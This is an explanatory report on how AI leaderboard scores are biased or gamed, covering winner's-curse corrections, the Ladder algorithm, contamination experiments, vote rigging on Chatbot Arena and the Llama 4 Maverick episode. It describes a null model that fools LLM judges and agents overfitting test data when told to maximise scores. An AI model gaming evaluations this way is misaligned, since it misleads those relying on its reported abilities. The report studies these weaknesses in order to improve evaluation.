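The small boards also show how often each entry finishes at each rank. The two leaders came first in 30.5 and 29.0 per cent of the draws, and the third-placed entry in 26.4 per cent. Xu and colleagues give each entry a rank interval that covers at least 80 per cent of its results. This interval runs from 1 to 6 for both leaders and from 5 to 21 for the two entries tied for ninth place.

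They then sort the entries into tiers, which are groups of entries that the available data cannot put in order. Starting from the top, they add an entry to the current tier if its interval and those of all the tier's members share at least one rank. Otherwise, the entry starts a new tier. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 of the 173 entries are in the top tier, and all of their intervals include rank 6.

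The boundary between the top two tiers is less firm than it looks. The fourteenth entry may be impossible to separate from the thirteenth and still land in the second tier, because its interval misses the rank that all the top-tier intervals share. Widening the intervals to cover 99 per cent of the results also expands the top tier to 29 entries.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks, including these six:

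| Benchmark | Tasks | Leader's score | Correction | Entries in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 86.78 | 3.86 | 19 of 81 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 69.00 | 3.07 | 5 of 7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 72.67 | 1.50 | 9 of 14 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 79.20 | 0.90 | 13 of 173 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 98.25 | 0.18 | 1 of 7 |
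| WildBench | 988 | 79.81 | 0.09 | 2 of 63 |

The corrections range from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceed 1 point on seven of the 14 benchmarks. The top tier has more than one entry on 12. The benchmarks aren't all independent, since one pools the tasks of three others, but the pattern is what the theory predicts. The largest corrections come from the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Where one entry is well ahead, as in the telecom test, luck has little effect on which entry ranks first, so the correction is small.

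The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to bring the top score's expected excess down to half a point, and about 63,000 to bring it down to a tenth of a point. Keeping the tasks secret wouldn't reduce this bias, because it doesn't depend on anyone having seen them.

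### How far to trust the correction

To check the method, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. They ranked the entries on one half and scored the winner again on the other. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the winner's error was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. The uncorrected error is higher than it would be on the full leaderboards, because halving the number of tasks multiplies the bias by about 1.4. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18.

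The correction worked poorly on some tests, despite its better average result. On LiveBench's instruction test, it left 3.22 points of a 7.83-point error. On the airline test it overcorrected, removing 5.94 points when the error was only 4.35. In a simulation with known true scores, it removed most of the bias, reducing the winner's average excess from 1.41 points to 0.21. Most of the noise remained, as the typical distance between the corrected score and the truth was still 1.55 points, down from 1.97.

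The method assumes that a benchmark's tasks are independent draws from one population and that the set of models is fixed. The proof also assumes that the models in each tier are exactly equal and that a clear gap separates the tiers, which Xu and colleagues call an idealisation. When the leader is far ahead, the method overcorrects. In a simulated contest between two models 10 points apart, the average correction was 0.18 points, although the real bias was under 0.01 points.

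The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified may not be independent, because they come from only 12 code repositories. When Xu and colleagues let all the tasks from one repository vary together, the correction for first place hardly changed (1.16 points), but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to 4. The estimate of how much the top score is too high therefore depends less on the assumption of independence than the count of entries that share the lead does. Neither figure accounts for contamination or for developers who publish only their best results or adjust a model after seeing its score.

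### How feedback lets a developer fit the noise

A developer can exploit a fixed test somewhat by choosing the best of many finished models, but can gain much more by using each score to decide what to submit next. Blum and Hardt (2015) show this in *The Ladder* with an attack that requires no ability at the task being tested.

Suppose a competition has 4,000 yes/no questions with hidden answers, and reports the exact score of every submission. A team submits 1,000 lists of random answers. Each scores close to 50 per cent, and the best will probably score about 52.6. The team then discards every list that scored below 50 and, for each question, takes the majority answer of the remaining lists. Each remaining list matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The combined list would score about 61 per cent. On new questions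 the team would still score about 50, because it has learned only about the answers to this test.

Few developers would do this on purpose, but someone who tries many small changes and keeps each one that raises the score does something similar. Some of the changes they keep are real improvements, and others just happen to suit the test questions. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes it as common practice to choose a model's training settings by their results on the test itself.

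### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report less. The organiser keeps the answers hidden, sets a margin and follows these steps:

1. The team submits an entry, and the organiser scores it privately.
2. If the score beats the team's last published score by more than the margin, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin and publishes it.
3. Otherwise the organiser publishes the old score again, and the team learns only that the new entry wasn't clearly better.
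4. The team may submit again, as often as it likes.

With a margin of 1 point, five submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Private score | More than 1 point above the published score? | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70.3 | No earlier score | 70 |
| Second | 70.9 | No | 70 |
| Third | 71.6 | Yes | 72 |
| Fourth | 72.8 | No | 72 |
| Fifth | 73.4 | Yes | 73 |

The random-guessing attack fails because almost every list gets the same reply, so the team can't tell the slightly better lists from the slightly worse ones. Each new published score exceeds the last by at least the margin, so a margin of 1 point allows only about 100 new scores, however many entries the team submits.

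If the organiser reports every score, the worst-case error grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of test questions. Under the Ladder, it grows with the cube root of log(k)/n. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 therefore multiplies the worst-case error by 10 with full reporting, but by only 1.26 under the Ladder. However, halving the error under the Ladder takes eight times as many questions, rather than four. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduces this to between five and six times by adding randomness. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can remove the error altogether, because the winner's curse remains even if the team fixes all its submissions in advance.

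The margin also hides small real gains. The median new record on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 was an increase of 0.8 points, which would have failed a 1-point margin. Blum and Hardt therefore offer a version that sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the best earlier one. They ran it on 1,785 submissions to a past competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, and it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. That competition had seen little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does not distort the ranking when entrants compete honestly. The evidence that it prevents gaming comes from the simulated attack.

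A team with several accounts can get around the limit. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions must grow in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the same guarantee. The Ladder also depends on hidden answers. Hugging Face's leaderboards used public benchmarks, which developers could run on their own machines as often as they liked, so withholding scores on the board would not have limited the feedback.

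### Why competitions suffered less than theory allows

Kaggle's contests are a good test of how much repeated submissions distort scores in practice. Kaggle hides the answers and splits each test at random into a public part, whose scores appear during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winners at the end. If contestants had fitted the noise in the public part, their private scores would be lower than their public ones.

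Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared the two scores in 120 contests, one with more than 35,000 submissions, and found little or no sign of this. They looked most closely at the four largest contests scored by accuracy. Among the top tenth of submissions, public scores were noticeably too high in only one of the four, by about 1 point. Five of the 34 accuracy contests had larger gaps. One of these had split its data unevenly, and the others had very small test sets, such as a public part with 90 examples or recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

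Some overfitting did occur. The gaps between public and private scores were often larger than chance alone would produce, especially among the top submissions, though tests of this size can detect even tiny differences. The same pattern appears when developers tune a model's settings automatically. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed earlier tuning experiments, using separate test data to check the chosen settings, and found no overfitting to the tuning scores in about 60 per cent of runs.

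One reason, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that a contestant who only checks whether a new entry clearly beats the old one uses the test much as the Ladder would allow, and ignores the small fluctuations that an attacker exploits. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this idea with AI agents that built and improved models on eight datasets. Some agents saw the exact score of each attempt, and others learned only whether it beat their previous best. On new data, the agents that didn't see exact scores did at least as well as those that did.

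Bertran and colleagues also asked a new agent to rebuild each model from a description of at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text). The rebuilt model came within 5 per cent of the original score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A description this short can't contain much information about individual test questions, so the result supports their explanation that good methods are usually simple, such as a familiar design with a few well-chosen settings.

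The protection disappeared when the agents could read the test data. Bertran and colleagues gave them the data and told them to maximise the score by any means. For several tasks, they also made overfitting easier by using smaller or noisier test sets. In 38 of 102 cases, the test score was then more than 10 per cent better than the score on new data.

### Why language-model boards may differ

On many language-model boards, the questions and answers are public, so developers' situation is closer to that last experiment than to a Kaggle contest. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote both the Ladder paper and the Kaggle study, describes a related problem in his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Older image-recognition benchmarks gave every competitor the same training data, but language models learn from huge collections of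 web text, and outsiders don't know how much of it resembles the test. A weaker model may therefore rank higher only because it was better prepared for the test.

The language model tests are also much smaller. The eight datasets that Bertran and colleagues used in their main experiments had at least 5,000 test examples each, and the largest Kaggle contests had far more. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and some of LiveBench's categories have fewer than 150. Roelofs and colleagues found their outliers mostly among small tests, although they attribute them partly to noise.

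The incentives may matter most. Kaggle decides its winners by the private scores, so a contestant who tunes a model to the public part of the test gains nothing and may lose the prize. Most live leaderboards rank models by their public scores and have no final round on unseen questions, so a developer who has tuned a model to the test keeps the higher rank until someone tests the model on new questions.

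## Controlled experiments: leaked questions, changed formats and rigged votes

Outsiders rarely know what a developer did, so they usually can't tell from a published score whether it reflects ability or a leaked test. In an experiment, researchers can make one change, such as adding the test questions to a model's training data, and measure the effect.

### Training on reworded questions

Developers usually guard against contamination with filters that search the training data for strings of words shared with a benchmark. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether this is enough. They reworded the questions of three benchmarks without changing the meaning, then trained open models on the reworded versions.

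| Benchmark | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

GPT-4 scored 67.0 on HumanEval at the time, so a small model had overtaken it without getting better at programming in general. The string search missed the reworded questions. Training on a Chinese translation of the MMLU questions had a similar effect, raising the score on the English version to 80.9.

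These figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical case, since the MMLU models were trained on the reworded questions 16 times. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a milder test that mixed three copies of six benchmarks into 10,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting model scored 10.8 points higher on average than one trained on 15,000 ordinary examples.

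Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse experiment and got a very different result. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, they planted up to 3,162 exact copies of the MATH test in the training data of small models. Up to ten copies made little difference, but with around 100, scores jumped to the maximum. When the team reworded the questions or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero because the models had memorised the text of the solutions.

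The two results are compatible. The largest model that Schaeffer and colleagues trained had 344 million parameters and could solve almost no competition mathematics without the leak. Llama 2 13B could already solve over a quarter of GSM8K, which probably helped it apply a leaked solution to a reworded question.

Language models often choose each word with some randomness, which also made memorised solutions harder to reproduce. Raising the randomness from zero to a common setting cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. For models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test, the factor was about two. A test that always takes the most probable next word is therefore the most likely to elicit memorised answers.

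### How much of the gain survives

A leaked test is normally a tiny part of a huge training set, and the model may be trained on it long before the model's release. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on text that contained questions from seven benchmarks, and withheld 10,000 other questions from the same benchmarks. A model with 1.6 billion parameters correctly answered 52 per cent of the withheld questions, 68 per cent of those that appeared four times in its training text and 95 per cent of those that appeared 144 times.

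This model had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that an influential 2022 study recommended as the best use of computing power. Many later models train on far more text, which gives them more time to forget leaked questions. Llama 3 70B reportedly used over ten times as many tokens per parameter. Bordt and colleagues also showed benchmark questions four times to a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. They then continued its normal training for 13 per cent of the time remaining, which removed 87 per cent of the gain and left about 2 points.

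*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) confirmed the pattern with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained at seven times the recommended ratio. Four copies of a question, scattered through the training data, added about 1 point, compared with nearly 16 in the earlier model of similar size. With 144 copies the gain was still 19 points, so the effect of heavy repetition persisted even with this much training.

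Forgetting may also be incomplete. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, planted five copies of GSM8K and the programming test MBPP near the start of a further round of training. By the end of that round, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. The team then gave both groups the kind of final training that most released models receive, using only clean practice problems. Afterward, the contaminated models scored higher again, in most cases by 2 to 4 points.

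Whether those points reflected real improvement depended on the type of final training. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, the contaminated models did better only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, they also did somewhat better on similar tests that had not leaked, so part of that gain was real. The paper's margins of error account for the limited number of test questions but not the variation between training runs, so gaps of 2 points could change if the experiment were repeated. Schaeffer and colleagues found that in models that had seen more than ten copies of the test, fine-tuning on similar problems instead weakened the memory of it.

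*Gaperon* (2025) reports deliberate contamination on a much larger scale. The team continued training some of its English and French models on 100 billion tokens of text that included benchmark test sets. The gains were smaller than the team had expected. The contaminated models could match the leading ones but not far exceed them, perhaps because the ordinary text in the mix limited how closely the models could fit the tests.

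An old leak in a large collection of web text is therefore less worrying than a recent one in the fine-tuning data, the kind that affected GSM8K and TruthfulQA on the first Open LLM Leaderboard.

### Accident, practice and cheating

In all these experiments, the researchers or developers planted the leak. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for unplanned leaks. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish that data, for examples that pose the same task as a test question in different words. Every problem in MBPP had at least one such duplicate, as did 76 per cent of the problems in CodeForces, a set of tasks from programming contests. All the standard filters together would have removed at most 11 per cent of the duplicates.

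The search also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles that the Olmo team had been reporting scores on. The team has since corrected the error. Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely find such mistakes elsewhere.

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the puzzles in a MuSR test set. The model's score rose from 66 to about 86 per cent on that half, and just as much on the other half, which it had not seen. It had apparently learned how MuSR puzzles work. Its score on another set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28 per cent, but that test was too hard to show much improvement, since guessing yields about 24 per cent.

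Results differed on other benchmarks. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one way of rewording them made the model worse. Training on reworded MBPP problems raised the score on the unseen half of MBPP by 7 points and on HumanEval by 12, which looks like a real improvement in programming.

The paper's most striking figure is a gain of 10 to 11 points on unseen MuSR puzzles at a "realistic" rate of contamination. It is doubtful that this rate is realistic for MuSR. The team took it from MBPP because they found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data. Applying it to all 125 puzzles in one half of the test also meant that one training example in 20 was a MuSR puzzle. In the Olmo model, more than half of the gap between the contaminated and clean versions arose because the clean version got worse during the second half of training.

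Training on test questions to raise a score is cheating, and rewording the questions to get past a filter makes it worse. If a developer filters the data carefully and still misses a duplicate, that is a mistake or a limit of the filters. Practice on similar tasks is legitimate, and GSM8K comes with a training set. But practice can produce the same result as the MuSR experiment, with a higher score on one benchmark and little change elsewhere. Readers can't tell from a score which of the three happened, and even a full record of the training data wouldn't show what the developer intended.

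### New questions of the same kind

A model that has memorised a test should do worse on new questions of the same type and difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested released models for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They hired people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 word problems modelled on GSM8K, and kept it private.

The result depends on the two tests being equally hard, so the team matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8 per cent of the time, barely better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Other volunteers solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes and 4.1 old ones, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

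The table shows some of the 63 models. The last column gives the change when the team repeated the comparison with a prompt whose solved examples did not come from GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change | Change with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 | −2.3 |
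| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9 | 82.5 | −4.4 | +0.5 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 87.2 | 84.6 | −2.6 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 91.4 | 90.0 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 | +0.6 |

All six of Microsoft's Phi models lost between 1.1 and 6.3 points with the standard prompt. Mistral's models lost between 0.9 and 3.5, except for the largest, which lost nothing. None of the 12 GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost more than 0.9. Zhang and colleagues also tested lesser-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and many did substantially worse on the new problems.

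Drops of this size can change a ranking. With the standard prompt, Math-Shepherd, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, scored 2 points above Claude 3 Opus on GSM8K and 7 points below it on GSM1k.

Many of the individual drops are less certain than the overall pattern. For a model that solves about half the problems, the 95 per cent margin of error on the change is about 4 points either way. Nine models lost more than 5 points with the standard prompt, but only three lost that much with both prompts: Yi-6B-Chat, Math-Shepherd and Cohere's Command.

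The top models' small drops have several possible explanations. Zhang and colleagues think that strong models can solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones, and point out that Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone. Also, a model that can solve 93 per cent of new problems can gain at most 7 points from memorised answers, so a small drop doesn't prove that its training data was clean. The paper also cites work by Srivastava and colleagues, who put new numbers into MATH questions and found signs of contamination in the leading models too.

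Leaked questions don't fully explain the drops either. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K text tended to lose more, but Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops even though it gave the test text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their published training data, yet their scores hardly dropped. Developers may also have collected problems similar to those in GSM8K, or picked the model version that scored best on it.

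The MuSR experiment shows that this method can miss the effect of practising one kind of question. A model trained on reworded puzzles did equally well on seen and unseen ones, so a retest with new MuSR puzzles would have found no drop. New questions of the same kind can expose memorised answers, but detecting such narrow practice requires a different test of the same ability. The GSM1k results are also from mid-2024, and the team promised to publish the problems by June 2025, after which they could leak as GSM8K had.

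### The same questions in another format

Models can also adapt to the form of a test. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on MMLU questions in more than 20 variations that should not matter to anyone who knows the answers. The paper comes from a team at SDAIA, the Saudi authority behind the BALSAM leaderboard.

Three changes to the test could move a model by up to eight places: replacing the letters A to D with rare symbols, always putting the right answer in the same position, or changing how the program reads the model's choice. The order of small and medium-sized models changed most. Some other variations had little effect.

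In the simplest variation, the team shuffled the options for three subjects, after making sure that no option referred to another, as "both A and B" does. Yi-6B, from the company 01-ai, fell from 41.3 to 33.0 per cent and from third place to ninth, while Llama2-13b-chat rose from joint ninth to fifth. The two largest base models stayed first and second. In the paper's table, nine of the 55 pairs of models swapped order.

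Three MMLU subjects contain only about 300 questions in total, so a score near 40 per cent has a margin of error of over 5 points. Several of the smaller moves could be chance. Yi-6B's fall is less likely to be chance, because the model also dropped to seventh or eighth place in two experiments on the whole of MMLU. Alzahrani and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to the benchmark's style but could not check its training data. Yi-6B's chat version also had the largest drop on GSM1k. Neither result proves overfitting, but the two tests used different subjects and methods.

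Newer work, including the *CreditAudit* tests with varied instructions, supports the general finding. The program that checks the answers can affect scores more than the wording does. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the LM Evaluation Harness the official solutions to MATH, one of its scoring methods marked only about 70 per cent of them correct. They worked with the harness's developers to fix the fault in August 2025.

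### Misleading an automatic judge

Some benchmarks have a language model grade written answers, as the second Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard does for ALRAGE. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested three English benchmarks of this type with a "null model", which returns the same text whatever the request. The null model achieved top-ranked results on all three: a win rate of 86.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0 after that benchmark's correction for length, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

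Anyone who read a few of the answers would notice the trick, so a board that publishes them has some protection. The paper presents the experiment as a proof of concept and warns that a cheat could use a language model to write less obvious answers. It doesn't show that ordinary answers mislead the judge nearly as much.

### Rigged votes

A voting leaderboard has no fixed questions to leak, but it depends on votes from strangers. Chatbot Arena hides models' names to prevent favouritism. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and four universities, found that users could often recognise a model from its answers. The team used past votes in a simulation to estimate how many dishonest votes it would take to promote a model near the top.

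| Move | Dishonest votes | Requests sent to the site |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Third to first | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The site chooses the pairs at random, so the favoured model appears in only a small share of them. The main obstacle to rigging the vote is therefore the number of requests it takes, and limiting requests per user is a useful defence.

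Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. In simulations on 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to raise a model's rank. A Bradley–Terry ranking calculates all the models' strengths together, so a vote between two models can also change a third model's rank. An attacker therefore wastes fewer requests than the first team had assumed.

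*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the weakness on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Dishonest voting raised some models by up to 20 places, and a combination of strategies raised them by up to 45. The largest gains required rigged votes equal to about a tenth of the dataset, which would be a very large number of votes on the live site. Gains of two or three places required less than 2 per cent of the dataset.

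Their other two strategies don't require dishonest votes. One adds copies of models that the favoured model tends to beat and its rivals don't. Ten copies moved one model from 19th place to fourth, though most gains were between one and seven places. The same weakness lets newcomers reverse an order based on average ranks. The other strategy concentrates requests on something the favoured model does well, such as a particular language. If many speakers of that language joined the site and voted honestly, the ranking would shift in the same way, and no filter for dishonest votes should stop it.

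A ranking can be fragile even when every vote is honest. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 0.003 per cent of the votes could change the top of a leaderboard, mainly because the leading models are so close. Ranking them in one tier would avoid the problem.

Both research teams that published simulations in early 2025 had warned Arena months earlier. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting suspicious voters. It then began adding logins and a CAPTCHA. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, such measures make an attack substantially more expensive. Min and colleagues tested several defences of their own and concluded that leaderboards need stronger ones.

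Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, propose that boards also publish how many forged votes each claim can withstand. Suppose model A has won 600 of 1,000 votes against model B. If 200 of A's wins were forged, the genuine votes would be tied at 400 each, so the claim that A is better can withstand almost 200 forgeries, minus an allowance for chance. If the attacker can change genuine votes, 100 are enough, because each change takes a win from one side and gives it to the other. In general, with n votes and a win rate of ½ + δ, the limits approach

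2δn forged votes, or δn altered votes

On 1.8 million real Arena votes, claims about clearly separated models could withstand about 2,000 forged votes. But when the method covered all pairs at once, it could not certify that GPT-4o was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even assuming every vote was genuine. The method doesn't prevent attacks, but readers can use it to see which differences are large enough to survive one. Differences between models at the top of a board are often too small.

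### Why these effects don't show how common gaming is

Researchers chose how many test questions to leak and how many votes to rig, so their results show what would happen if someone did the same. Estimating how often this happens in practice would require a representative sample of developers or voters and a reliable way to detect cheating.

There is little evidence on whether voters manipulate leaderboards. In early 2025 Arena said that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking, but a successful attempt might go unnoticed. *3D Arena* (2025), on a voting leaderboard for models that generate 3D objects, reports that a statistical check flagged 31 of 8,096 users, or 0.4 per cent. The check identifies people whose votes differ sharply from everyone else's, so it could flag an honest user with unusual taste and miss a cheat who usually votes with the majority.

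On benchmark leaderboards, the opportunity to cheat is easier to measure than the cheating itself. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 24 leaderboards for text, speech, images and video. Of the 15 that rank models by benchmark scores, eight both publish their test data and accept models from outside developers.

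GSM1k comes closest to measuring overfitting in practice because it tested released models. But Zhang and colleagues chose which models to include, so the three large, repeatable drops among 63 models can't show how common such drops are across the field. Each drop could have come from leaked questions, heavy practice on similar problems, or choosing the version with the best GSM8K score.

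## Audit of a live board: private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena offers some direct evidence of how developers behave on a live board. In April 2025 users objected to one developer's entry, and later that month researchers published an audit of the whole board.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, one of its Llama 4 models, had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in *llama 4*. That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* points out that the tested version was not the one available to the public.

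The board, then called LMArena, responded on 8 April that Meta's reading of the board's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was a model customised to please human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The board also released more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the model's answers in these contests were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

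AiNews quotes a Meta spokesperson calling the entry "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmarks, but that is a different accusation. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's favour that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". Readers could not tell from the name, however, that the downloadable model would behave differently.

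The board then tested the released model, which ranked 32nd. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models that ranked higher, most of which had been out for some time.

A fall of 30 places is almost certainly too large to be due to chance. The score of 1417 was probably a fair measure of how much voters liked the experimental model, and more votes would only have made it more precise. But readers mistook it for the score of a model they could use.

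### Counting the private variants

Three weeks later, Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which combined several sources covering about 2 million contests, 243 models and 42 developers. The board's published data excludes contests with private variants, so the team also ran a script that visited the site about 150 times a day between January and March 2025. In each contest, the script asked both models to identify themselves. The board discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so the visits should not have affected the ranking.

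The script found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon in 5,864 contests. A smaller search of the board's separate ranking for image tasks found another 16 from Meta. The team could not identify the developers of 14 other models.

Models' answers about their origin aren't fully reliable. Several of the board's own test systems gave answers identifying them as ChatGPT or a Google model, and the team had to correct these by hand. The team identified two of Meta's 27 variants from a single answer each, but most from ten or more. The board did not dispute the count in its published reply. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests alongside some 400 public models. Private testing was common, and Meta did much more of it in those months than anyone else the team could identify.

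What Meta gained is less clear. Neither the scores nor the purposes of the 27 variants are public. Meta released two Llama 4 models and previewed a third, so the 27 may not all have been candidates for the same entry. Outsiders cannot tell whether the experimental Maverick scored highest among them, or by how much.

Private testing seems to predate the audit. On 14 November 2024 a Gemini model reached first place, on 20 November a version of ChatGPT replaced it, and on 21 November another Gemini model retook the lead. Singh and colleagues argue that no developer could build and test a new model in a week, so Google must have been testing several at once. That is plausible, but Google would have needed only two models to produce this sequence.

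### Who was allowed to test

The most serious accusation in the audit is that private testing was an undisclosed policy that benefited a few preferred developers. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories.

Many of the authors had a stake in the matter, as the paper discloses. The Canadian company Cohere, which led the research, competes on the board, although other authors came from universities and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The authors explain, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, that they contacted the board's operators in November 2024 because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests. They first learned during those discussions that others were testing several variants privately. The operators also had an interest, since they were defending the board's reputation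 and depend on developers to enter their models.

Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. It said it had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. The audit's list partly supports this. It includes private variants from small companies such as Reka and StepFun, along with six from Cohere, three from OpenAI and one from xAI.

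But the same reply includes a promise that a future policy "will explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants. The existing policy evidently did not spell this out, so a developer who had read it could reasonably have entered one model and stopped. The evidence shows that developers who knew what to ask for had an advantage, at least until Cohere and others found out, but it doesn't show that the board refused anyone.

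Arena also wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models. The experimental Maverick is a clear exception.

### What two identical copies showed

To measure the benefit of private testing, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without disclosing this to the board's operators. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. They also entered two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

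Chatbot Arena's operators objected that the paper had left out the margins of error. They put the copies' scores at 1069, plus or minus 27, and 1054, plus or minus about 20 (the paper gives the second as 1052). Because the two ranges overlap, they concluded that the copies had performed alike and that there was "no evidence that rankings would differ".

The statistical part of this objection is right. With those margins, two identical models would differ by about 14 points on average, and by up to 34 points in 95 per cent of cases, so a gap of 17 points is ordinary noise. If the two larger variants had similar margins, their 38-point gap is slightly more than chance would usually produce, so part of it was probably real.

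However, a developer who publishes only the better of two scores benefits from noise. The higher score of two such copies would overstate the model's true score by about 7 points on average. The developer gains even though the overlapping ranges show that neither copy was better. In slides for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, Singh and colleagues repeat the experiment and describe it as the most conservative case.

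Whether the ranks would differ depends on how the board sets them. Under the method its founders published in 2024, models with overlapping ranges could share a rank. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) says in a footnote that the board did not allow ties at the time of writing. Under that rule, one copy has to rank above the other.

### How many points the best of 27 is worth

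The two sides disagree most about how much private testing raises a score. In the paper's second version, the summary gives the simulated benefit as about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but an appendix gives it as about 50 points from 20 variants. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, because more variants should give a larger gain.

The simulation draws each variant's score from a normal distribution centred on 1200 and keeps the highest. The result therefore depends on the standard deviation, which the researchers chose rather than measured from real variants. A gain of 100 points from 10 draws implies a standard deviation of 65, and a gain of 50 from 20 draws implies 27.

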